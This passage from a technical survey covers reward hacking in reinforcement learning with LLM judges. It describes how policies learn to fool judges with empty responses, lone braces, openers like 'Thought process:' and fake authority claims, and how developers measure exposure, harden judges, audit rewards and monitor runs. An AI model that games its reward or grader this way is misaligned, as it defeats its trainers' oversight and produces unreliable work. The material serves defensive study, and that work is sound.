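| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | to solve the problem without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | to use the phrase while solving the problem |

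Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Less common ones usually disappeared, because correct responses also earned rewards and rarely contained them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage became more frequent along with correct answers, and accuracy plateaued.

A false positive doesn't affect training if the policy never triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which the team also trained, never wrote "python", so its training went about as well as with a perfect checker. The checker also has to reward the trigger reliably. When it accepted only half of the wrong responses containing "python", the policies didn't learn to exploit the word. When it accepted 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

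The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the harm from an error in other scorers depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combined the two measurements in one number. If a policy writes N responses per training step, the exposure of a pattern is

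exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

which is the number of times per step that the pattern should earn a reward at the start of training.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. It answers with a lone brace 4% of the time, and the judge accepts 63% of these answers, so the brace's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 6.5. The judge accepts another string 90% of the time, but the policy writes it in only 0.3% of its responses, so its exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.90 ≈ 0.7. The brace is the higher priority to fix, because no policy in the main experiments exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. An audit of the judge alone would rank the two strings in the opposite order.

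Exposure also gives a rough date. From their main runs, Lyu and colleagues estimated the step t at which exploitation begins for an exposure of x:

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

This puts the brace at about step 40 and the second string at about step 400. The step is nearly proportional to 1/x, as expected if exploitation requires a roughly fixed number of rewards. The actual numbers were between 234 and 804.

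### Seeding the patterns

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with integer answers. Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of empty response: the 13 that Huang and colleagues had tested, plus openers such as "Thought process:". Only 19 of the unmodified policy's 174,760 responses were of these kinds, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything.

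The team therefore trained the policy to write empty responses more often. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty responses. Each kind of empty response made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that each kind had each share once. This separated how often the policy wrote each kind from how often the judge accepted it.

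Before training, the team measured each propensity on 4,000 responses and each false-positive rate on 471 problems. They then trained the policies with GRPO for 300 steps, with a judge as the only source of reward. They considered exploitation to have begun when accepted wrong responses of one kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, hard and easy questions, and three policies. Nine used three other judges on hard questions, and three used a policy that hadn't seen any empty responses in fine-tuning.

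Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, none of them with the unseeded policy. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

The false-positive rate is still useful on its own. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of possible comparisons, and a higher false-positive rate in 93.7%. Ranking patterns by the judge's accuracy on ordinary responses was correct in only 37.9% of these comparisons, which is worse than chance. A developer who can't measure propensity should still test the judge on empty responses.

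### Predictions recorded before training

In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Six of these runs used policies fine-tuned on only two of the patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The table shows one run for each pair.

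| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes, at step 60 |
| | assertion with an empty explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | lone brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes, at step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | assertion with an empty explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes, at step 60 |
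| | imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

A second run for each pair had the same result, so all six predictions were correct. Exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time, but always earlier than the central estimate.

In the other four runs, the team repeated a main run but used a program to reject one pattern. In three of them, the predicted pattern was the first one the policy exploited. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in all four.

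Exposure also explains why these policies exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge in every run on hard questions but exploited its parent in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while its parent accepted them on 13% and 37%. With the parent, only one of the three policies had a pattern whose exposure reached 1.92, and only that policy exploited the parent.

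Of the two judges released in 2026, Qwen3.6 was vulnerable almost only to the lone brace, and accepted no other pattern on more than 3.2% of problems. The team correctly predicted that a policy fine-tuned with only 0.3% braces wouldn't exploit this judge. With Qwen3.8, the highest exposure would have been below 0.17, so the team didn't train a policy against it.

### Why hard questions matter

Exploitation occurred only on the hard questions, of which the original policy solved about 17%. On the easy questions, of which it solved about 76%, even patterns with exposures up to 9.4 didn't spread. The judges accepted 14.7% of empty responses on both sets, so their false-positive rates don't explain the difference.

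It comes from the other responses in the group. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q, the GRPO formula gives each accepted response an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Apart from xVerify, which was almost never fooled, the judges initially accepted about 20% of responses to the hard questions, which gave each accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. They initially accepted about 64% of responses to the easy questions, which gave an advantage of about 0.7. Each accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard question.

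Rejected exploits matter too, since they get a negative advantage. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. If the judge accepts the lone brace 63% of the time, the brace earns far more than average on hard questions and slightly less than average on easy ones. Its exposure is 6.5 in both cases. Lyu and colleagues also tested a score that accounts for this:

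propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This score raised the share of correct comparisons in the 24 runs from 97.4% to 99.3%, mainly by lowering the ranks of patterns that hadn't spread on easy questions.

The same effect helps explain the failed prediction. After the team blocked the first pattern the policy exploited, the imitation system message had the highest exposure. But the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for responses overall, so the message had little advantage and didn't spread. The policy exploited the claim of authority instead. The corrected score wouldn't have predicted this either, since it ranked the claim of authority second.

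Removing easy questions from a dataset, as ByteDance does, therefore leaves the questions on which exploits receive the largest advantages. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of difficulty, though, because the hard and easy questions came from different mixtures of sources.

### When a second pattern takes over

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it can't show which weakness the policy will be exploiting at the end of a run. In the Qwen2.5-7B run in the table, the policy first exploited the lone brace, then "Thought process:" only ten steps later. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace.

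At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of all responses, compared with 69% of those with the brace and 86% of those with the opener. The brace was initially nearly four times as common as the opener. Once braces filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so only the opener still earned more than average.

A second pattern took over in three of the four runs where the rarer pattern had the higher false-positive rate. These later patterns had exposures between 0.89 and 1.46 before training, so an exposure below 1.92 doesn't mean a pattern is safe for the whole run. In the fourth run, the policy stopped writing the rarer pattern before it could spread.

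Blocking only the most exposed pattern may also achieve little. In the two runs where the team blocked the first pattern exploited, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

### From seeded policies to ordinary training

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues taught the policy to write the patterns. Empty responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than ordinary training data would contain. The two-pattern runs are more realistic, but they don't show how an ordinary policy begins to write these patterns. The team also tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, on integer answers, and could detect only patterns it already knew. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from just three fine-tuned policies.

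The value of 1.92 applies to runs of 300 steps with 256 responses per step and is not a general limit. A longer run gives rarer patterns more time to spread. In a larger batch, the same count is a smaller share of the responses and probably has less effect on each update.

Other training settings also affect exploitation. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write programs in environments with known loopholes. Policies that exploited a loophole more often before training didn't always reach a 50% exploit rate sooner. Sampling more responses per question made policies reach that rate sooner, and presenting easy questions before hard ones made exploitation worse. Exposure can therefore rank the patterns within one planned run, but it isn't enough to compare runs with different settings.

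Deng and colleagues instead fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when exploitation would dominate in a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator needs earlier runs in which exploitation occurred on questions from the same set.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied reward errors that nobody had planted. The reward came from an existing set of programming tasks with about three tests each, and Zhang used a much larger set of tests to identify wrong programs that passed. Sampling 16 programs per task before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow over 400 steps, and a policy trained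 with the larger set of tests was only 0.2 points more accurate than one trained with the original tests.

This may be partly because the wrong programs had little in common. In the largest group of errors, all 55 programs were different, so rewarding one didn't make the policy write the others. A lone brace, by contrast, is the same response to every question.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how much this matters by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions. They kept the false-positive rate fixed by having the checker accept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question, and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded responses were wrong. After GRPO training, this fell to about 2% when every question had its own wrong answer, and rose to about 79% when all the questions shared one.

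This happens because all the questions train the same parameters. When the judge accepts the wrong answer on one question, the model becomes more likely to give it on the others, and a rejection makes it less likely. Li and colleagues also found that removing the shared wrong answer left the model up to 38 percentage points more accurate than removing an equal number of scattered errors. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Still, when two patterns have similar exposure, it makes sense to start by fixing the one the judge accepts on more questions.

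### Searching for unlisted weaknesses

A developer can calculate exposure only for known patterns. Fuzzing, a standard software testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs, can reveal others. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to rule-based checkers for mathematics, software tool calls, and code. The method generates altered responses, runs each through a lenient and a strict checker, and collects those that only the lenient one accepts.

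A deliberately faulty mathematics checker, which took the first number in the response as the answer, accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28. A check for contradictory answers caught none of those 28, and a tighter numerical comparison caught them all.

The widely used Math-Verify library accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had labeled wrong. All ten mentioned the correct number in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the prompt requires. A stricter checker rejected all 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

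Exploits were also easy to find by trial and error. A search program tried responses from a fixed list, with the faulty mathematics checker's reward as its only feedback. It found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four attempts in all of them. But the list was short and full of likely exploits, and Ray didn't train a language model. Fuzzing shows which responses a checker accepts, so the developer still has to sample the policy to estimate how often it writes them.

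### Measuring the direction of the errors

Some weaknesses are general tendencies to reward the wrong quality, rather than separate patterns. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured such a tendency before training. Their policies had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and cite the features of the request that mattered. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could compute exactly which features mattered.

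The team built several flawed scorers and tested each one on explanations of known quality. The **selection error** is the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two explanations. The team also recorded whether each scorer was **optimistic** (on average, it gave explanations more reward than they deserved) or **pessimistic** (it gave them less). The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy that started with a true reward of 0.731.

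| Scorer | Selection error | True reward after training | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | improvement |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 | padding |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.504 | 0.714 | almost no updates |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 | weaker learning |
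| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875 and 0.840 | no clear harm |

The scorer in the second row is optimistic because it does not penalize extra features. Citing every feature always gives enough information to determine the decision, so the policy learned to cite more of them. In the first run, this scorer's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The scorer that checked only the decision soon gave every response the same reward, and 137 of 150 steps produced no update. In a single run, a language model judge with a selection error of 0.090 did no measurable harm.

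For the same amount of selection error, optimistic scorers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. Rad and colleagues likewise found that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J.

The team repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The scorer that encouraged padding reduced the true reward in all ten repetitions, though only seven of the reductions were clearly distinguishable from zero. The reductions ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and the team couldn't explain the difference. The audit can therefore flag a dangerous scorer, but it can't predict how large the reduction will be.

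The outcome again depends partly on the policy. Phi-3.5-mini lost almost no reward when it began training with a true reward of 0.672. After more fine-tuning raised its starting reward to 0.764, the same scorer reduced its final reward by 0.087.

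## Hardening the judge and watching the run

A developer who knows which wrong responses a judge accepts can filter them out before they reach the judge, retrain the judge, or have a more trusted checker grade some responses during the training run. These repairs range from adding a few lines of code to running a second grader throughout training. None of them catches every wrong response, so the developer also needs to monitor the run.

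### Rejecting responses with no answer

The easiest fix is a program that looks for a final answer where the prompt asked for one, usually in a box, and gives a reward of 0 if it finds none. These responses never reach the judge. The table shows what the program would do with some invented responses to the subset question, whose reference answer is 524288.

| Response | Contents of the box | What happens |
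| --- | --- | --- |
| "Thought process:" | no box | reward of 0 |
| A lone brace | no box | reward of 0 |
| Correct working that breaks off before the end | no box | reward of 0 |
| A box around a lone brace | a brace | goes to the judge, unless the program also requires a digit |
| A box around "the number of subsets" | words | goes to the judge, unless the program also requires a digit |
| A boxed 524287 and a sentence insisting that it is right | 524287 | goes to the judge, which should receive only the number |

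The program should catch unfinished solutions as well as empty ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) trained five policies with General-Verifier as the judge, and all five collapsed. The policies submitted solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge invented the missing answer and approved it.

Requiring a response to contain an answer is safer than blocking known strings. Li and colleagues used an automated search to collect short strings that judges accept in place of an answer. They removed every string that contained an unusual symbol, a role label or a word such as "answer". At least one of the remaining strings still fooled Qwen3-30B, a general model, on 94.5% of questions, compared with 98.3% before the filtering. A response of just "Okay," was enough on 87% of GSM8K questions.

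The program can't stop a response with something other than an answer in the box. Requiring a digit helps when the reference is a number, but when it is a word such as "stopped", the program can't distinguish an answer from an evasion.

It also doesn't protect against wrong answers with misleading text attached. When Li and colleagues added their strings to the end of incorrect solutions, Omni-Judge, a specialized judge based on Llama 3, accepted 58.1% of the solutions. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 27.5%, and the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23%. Sending the judge only the contents of the box removes any text outside the box.

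The program will reject some correct responses that lack a box. This should do little lasting harm, because the policy can learn to use the box.

### Adding empty responses to the training data

A developer who trains the judge can also teach it to reject responses with no answer. Zhao and colleagues did this for Master-RM, a retrained version of the judge that Su and colleagues had built from 160,000 labeled responses.

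They sampled 20,000 questions from the same data and had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step. They kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it NO. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". None of these sentences matched the ten strings they used for testing. They then fine-tuned a 7B and a 32B Qwen2.5 model on all 180,000 examples.

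| | Judge of Su and colleagues, 7B | Master-RM, 7B | Master-RM, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average false-positive rate on ten strings | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Highest rate for one string on one dataset | 11.5% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench | 95.0% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.8% |

Adding only NO labels could have made the judge too strict, but the 7B model stayed about as accurate as before. The human labels came from five of the researchers, who graded 500 responses and settled disagreements by majority vote. They could use search engines but not language models.

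The method takes few resources and is easy to copy, but developers should remove any first sentence that contains the reference answer. The first sentence of a solution to an easy question may already give the answer, and labeling it NO would teach the judge to reject a correct response.

Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed responses and didn't train a policy with it, so they didn't show that it prevents a collapse. The protection also seems fairly narrow. When Li and colleagues tried their larger collection of strings on MATH questions, at least one string fooled Master-RM on 9.6% of them, compared with 10.8% for the judge without the added examples. Training on the first sentences helped the judge reject openers and similar text, but made little difference to other kinds of string.

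### Training on strings that fool judges

Li and colleagues used the strings from their search as training data. For each judge they built 10,000 examples, half labeled YES and half NO. The YES examples gave the reference answer in untidy formats. The NO examples included the strings alone, the strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, so it took little compute.

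Before this training, at least one string from a separate test collection fooled Qwen3-30B on 98.3% of questions. Afterwards, the figure was 0.4%, and the judge still accepted 99.9% of correct answers.

The team then trained a very small policy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with each version of the judge. The policy wrote 8,000 responses over 500 steps of GRPO. The team did ten runs for each judge on each dataset and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

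| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong responses accepted per run | 655 (mean) | 42 (mean) | 86 (median) | 17 (median) |

If the two judges were equally safe, all five collapses on MATH would occur with the same judge only about 3% of the time. For the three collapses on GSM8K, the figure is about 21%, so that count is weak evidence by itself. The drop in accepted wrong responses on GSM8K is stronger evidence.

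The policies averaged 19.0% accuracy on MATH with the hardened judge and 15.4% with the original. Both figures are rough because the team counted a response as correct if it contained the reference anywhere or if the numbers matched.

A program that rejects any response without an answer might have provided most of this benefit without retraining. Of the wrong responses that the original judge accepted, 88% were empty, and this program would have rejected all of those. Li and colleagues didn't test such a program, so their experiment can't show how much retraining would add to it.

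The original judge also accepted fewer wrong responses from a stronger policy. In three runs with a 7B policy, it accepted 96, 164 and 191, all below the threshold for a collapse. The larger policy solved more problems, so it could gain less reward from empty responses.

Hardening worked less well on Omni-Judge. Training it on whatever strings the search had found slightly raised its false-positive rate on the test collection, to about 32%. Two kinds of string made up most of that training data. When the team divided the strings into nine kinds and gave each kind equal weight, the rate dropped to 10.0%. On 3,954 strings from a later search, the balanced version's rate was 12.3%, compared with 31% for the unbalanced version.

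The variety of the strings mattered more than how many there were or how well each one worked. Ten strings chosen to cover all nine kinds reduced the rate to 4.0%, while the ten that had fooled the judge most often left it at 98.2%. Each of these results comes from a single fine-tuning run. The team couldn't confirm the benefit in reinforcement learning, because its small policy never exploited Omni-Judge's weakness, even when the judge hadn't been repaired.

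### Updating the judge during the run

A judge that developers repair before training stays the same while the policy changes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the judge at every step. Its judge, VerifyRM, reads the question, reference and response like the other judges, but outputs a score between 0 and 1 rather than a written verdict.

To train the first version, the team collected 65,000 responses from 11 models. The Math-Verify library and Qwen3-4B each labeled every response, and the team kept the 58,700 whose two labels matched. The 1.5B-parameter VerifyRM was right on 89.4% of the mathematics cases in VerifyBench, compared with 84.4% for the 8B version of xVerify.

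During reinforcement learning, each step first updates the policy with GRPO, using VerifyRM's scores as rewards. It then updates VerifyRM on pairs of responses, which the system builds as follows:

1. From the policy's responses to a question, it picks one at random that Math-Verify accepts.
2. A language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. Math-Verify checks the rewritten response. If it accepts the response, the language model tries again.
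4. VerifyRM learns to score the original above the rewritten version. If a question yields no valid pair, the system skips it.

The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(s_correct − s_wrong)

where the two values of s are VerifyRM's scores before their conversion to the range from 0 to 1. If both responses score 3, the loss is 0.69. If the wrong one drops to 1, the loss falls to 0.13. Because one response is a rewrite of the other, they should have much the same style and length, so VerifyRM can reduce the loss mainly by paying attention to the answer. This may be why the method works even though the pairs include no empty responses.

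Math-Verify is well suited to the first step. On the mathematics cases in VerifyBench, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct. It is less reliable in the third step, because 204 of the 738 responses it rejected were correct. A rewritten response that was still correct but oddly formatted could therefore be labeled wrong in the data.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 mathematics questions. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks.

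| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM without updates | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM with updates | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints an average of 38.9% for the Qwen policy with the fixed judge, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

With the fixed judge, the Qwen policy collapsed at around step 120, as its training reward approached 1. When the judge was updated, the reward stayed near 0.5. VerifyRM's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed around 89.7% throughout the updates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished the fixed judge from the updated one.

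The updates prevented the collapse, but the result was only about half a point better than with Math-Verify alone. The updates also require training a second model and generating new wrong responses throughout the run. The correct examples are all answers that a rule accepts, so a developer would need another source of correct examples for questions with free-form answers.

### Using a trusted checker for some of the rewards

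A trusted checker, such as a much larger model, a slow program or a person, is usually too slow or expensive to grade every response, but it could grade some of them.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with the arithmetic task in which they had planted errors, using the flawed checker for most steps and the exact one for the rest. Where the errors had caused accuracy to plateau, using the exact checker every tenth step mostly solved the problem. Where they had caused a collapse, using it every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and they had to use it every second step to prevent it.

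In most cases the policy kept writing the text that triggered the errors, but it also solved the problem. The flawed checker then accepted every response, so the steps it graded produced no updates, and the policy learned only from those the exact checker graded.

This also suggests why occasional checks can't stop a collapse. If the flawed steps reduce the policy's accuracy to 1%, a group of four responses contains a correct one only about 4% of the time. In the other groups, the exact checker gives every response a 0, and the policy learns nothing from them.

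The alternative is to check some responses at every step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such a check an audit and proves that something like it is necessary. The training record contains questions, responses, rewards and updates, and these would all be the same if different accepted responses were wrong, so no method that uses only this record can guarantee that it will detect accepted errors. The proof doesn't apply if the developer knows more about the task, for example that "Thought process:" is never a correct answer.

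Their correction audits a random share ρ of the accepted responses. It uses the errors it finds to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely, and moves the policy the opposite way. Each error gets a weight of 1/ρ, so it counts four times if the audit covers a quarter of the accepted responses.

Moving against h can also make correct responses less likely, because they depend on the same parameters. The full method therefore subtracts part of h first:

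v = h − (g · h / |g|²) g

Here g is the estimated direction that increases the judge's acceptance rate. Removing the part of h that lies along g leaves that rate roughly unchanged, so v mainly shifts probability from wrong responses that the judge accepts to correct responses.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a model with half a billion parameters. The model had to convert six digits into twelve by a given rule, but the flawed checker read only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned a reward. The table gives averages over five runs of 20 rounds.

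| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Full method, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Full method, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple method (using h), all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple method (using h), a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

When the full method audited a quarter of the accepted responses, it averaged 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. It learned faster than the simple method early on, but the simple method did as well or slightly better by the end, so a developer could reasonably start with the simple one.

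This test was favorable because the audits were never wrong, the flawed checker rejected no correct answers, and more than a third of the responses were wrong but accepted from the start. If only 1% of accepted responses were wrong, 72 random audits would find no errors about half the time. Audits are therefore better at controlling an exploit that has begun to spread than at finding a rare one.

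### What to log and how often

Some measurements cost almost nothing, and the developer can record them at every step:

- the average training reward
- the share of responses rejected for having no answer
- the median response length
- the KL divergence from the starting model
- the share of groups in which all rewards are equal
- the most common final answers and how often each occurs

The oracle reward costs more, because a trusted checker has to grade a sample of the same responses. The developer should record accepted wrong responses and rejected correct ones separately, because

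training reward − oracle reward = share accepted but wrong − share rejected but correct

and errors of the two kinds can cancel out. A gap of zero could mean no errors, or 10% of each kind.

The trusted checker may share weaknesses with the judge, so a person should read at least some of the accepted responses.

Egashira and colleagues computed the oracle reward at every step from 256 responses, but their exact checker was a simple program. For a checker that needs more compute, the exposure audit can roughly indicate how often to check. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began, and as it spread, the rate of these rewards rose to as much as 3.4 times its initial level. If the highest exposure is 3 rewards per step, the lowest count and the fastest rate put the start of exploitation at about 234 / (3 × 3.4), or 23 steps.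 Checking every ten steps would then allow two checks before exploitation was likely to begin. This estimate covers only known patterns in runs like those of Lyu and colleagues.

Checking 256 responses every ten steps means checking one response in ten. If the trusted checker costs ten times as much per response as the judge, this doubles the cost of grading. A smaller sample is cheaper but less precise. A measured error rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points with 256 responses and about 4.3 with 100.

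Shrinking responses and surging divergence, which Zhao and colleagues observed in a collapsed run, should prompt an extra check right away. So should a training reward that suddenly approaches 1, as happened with the fixed VerifyRM.

These signs don't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. Two of the ten MATH runs with Li and colleagues' hardened judge also ended with very short responses, although neither met the definition of a collapse. Tracking length can also miss an exploit, since a policy may fool its judge with long strings of random characters. A growing share of accepted wrong responses is much stronger evidence, and if those responses resemble one another, the developer should stop the run.

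### Reading a log

Suppose a run uses questions whose answers are short phrases. A program already rejects responses without a box, and the exposure audit found at most 3 rewards per step. The developer checks 256 responses every ten steps. The table shows some of the results, which are all invented.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Accepted but wrong | Rejected but correct | Median length in tokens | KL divergence |
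| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 2% | 3% | 410 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 3% | 2% | 425 | 0.02 |
| 70 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 3% | 2% | 420 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7% | 2% | 390 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 27% | 1% | 215 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 78% | 0% | 24 | 0.60 |

Up to step 70, the two rewards rise together and the errors stay rare. At step 80, most measures still look healthy. The oracle reward is at its highest point so far, and length and divergence have barely changed. But accepted wrong responses in the sample have risen from about 8 to about 18. That increase is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

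The developer should read those 18 responses before deciding. If they contain 18 different mistakes, training can continue, perhaps with another check after five steps. If 12 of them have "the value requested above" in the box, the policy has found an exploit and the run should stop. Someone who watched only the training reward would see good progress at step 80 and even better at step 90, when the policy is already getting worse. By step 100, the length and divergence make the problem obvious, but the policy answers only 10% of the questions correctly.

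After stopping the run, the developer can search the saved responses for the phrase and return to the last checkpoint where it was still rare. Resuming from step 80 would be a mistake, because that policy already writes the phrase often, which gives training more chances to reward it.

The developer needs to repair the judge before training resumes. They could add responses with this phrase and similar evasions, labeled NO, to its training data, then run the new judge on the saved responses from steps 70 to 80 to check that it rejects the evasions and still accepts the correct answers. They should also measure the exposure of the other known patterns again, since the policy may switch to one of them.

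## Checking whole solutions, open-ended answers and agent actions

If the task is to prove that a set of 19 elements has 524288 subsets, every response can end in the right number, so the judge has to assess the argument. Suppose the reference proof says that each element is either in a subset or out of it, which gives 2^19 possibilities. Two invented responses show the difficulty:

- **Doubling proof:** Each new element doubles the number of subsets, because every existing subset can either include it or not. The empty set has one subset, and 19 doublings give 524288.
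- **Pattern argument:** Sets with one, two and three elements have 2, 4 and 8 subsets. The pattern continues, so the answer is 2^19 = 524288.

The doubling proof is valid but differs from the reference. The pattern argument lacks a reason why the pattern continues, yet it shares the expression 2^19 with the reference. Essays and sequences of actions are similarly hard to check against a reference, since a good one may look nothing like it. Most methods for such tasks replace the single comparison with a list of smaller checks, and a policy can exploit whatever the list leaves out.

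### Right answers from invalid reasoning

A judge that compares only final answers would reward the pattern argument. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from final answers alone. Four annotators helped sort the faults into six types.

| Fault | Cases | Example |
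| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored condition | 34 | divides by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for all n |
| Miracle step | 21 | writes the correct answer after a confused passage, with no derivation |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case |
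| Harmless error | 15 | finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| |

These faults aren't equally serious. A grader might take off one point for an ignored condition, but a miracle step means the written work doesn't solve the problem. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model has often memorized the answer during earlier training. When they asked for an answer with no working, the correct answer was among the model's top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other faults. Memorization probably contributes, though a model can also narrow down the candidates in other ways.

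Their remedy is a reward model that scores the whole solution against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that problem. It penalizes unjustified jumps even when the final answer is right. On AIME 2024, training with rubrics instead of final answers raised the share of questions with at least one valid solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell by 71%. Even after rubric training, however, the share of questions with at least one correct final answer was 21.3 points higher than the share with a valid solution.

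### Grading a proof against a reference

Mathematics competitions use marking schemes that divide a fixed number of points among the steps of a proof. A scheme for the subset problem might give two points for relating each element to a factor of 2, four for proving that relation and one for the final number. The doubling proof would earn all seven points, and the pattern argument perhaps two or three.

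*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025, not the General-Reasoner team) tested how much such a scheme helps. Five experts scored, from 0 to 7, 435 proofs written by language models, and six models then graded the same proofs. The table gives the average difference between the models' scores and the experts', in points.

| Grader | No extra material | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
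| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

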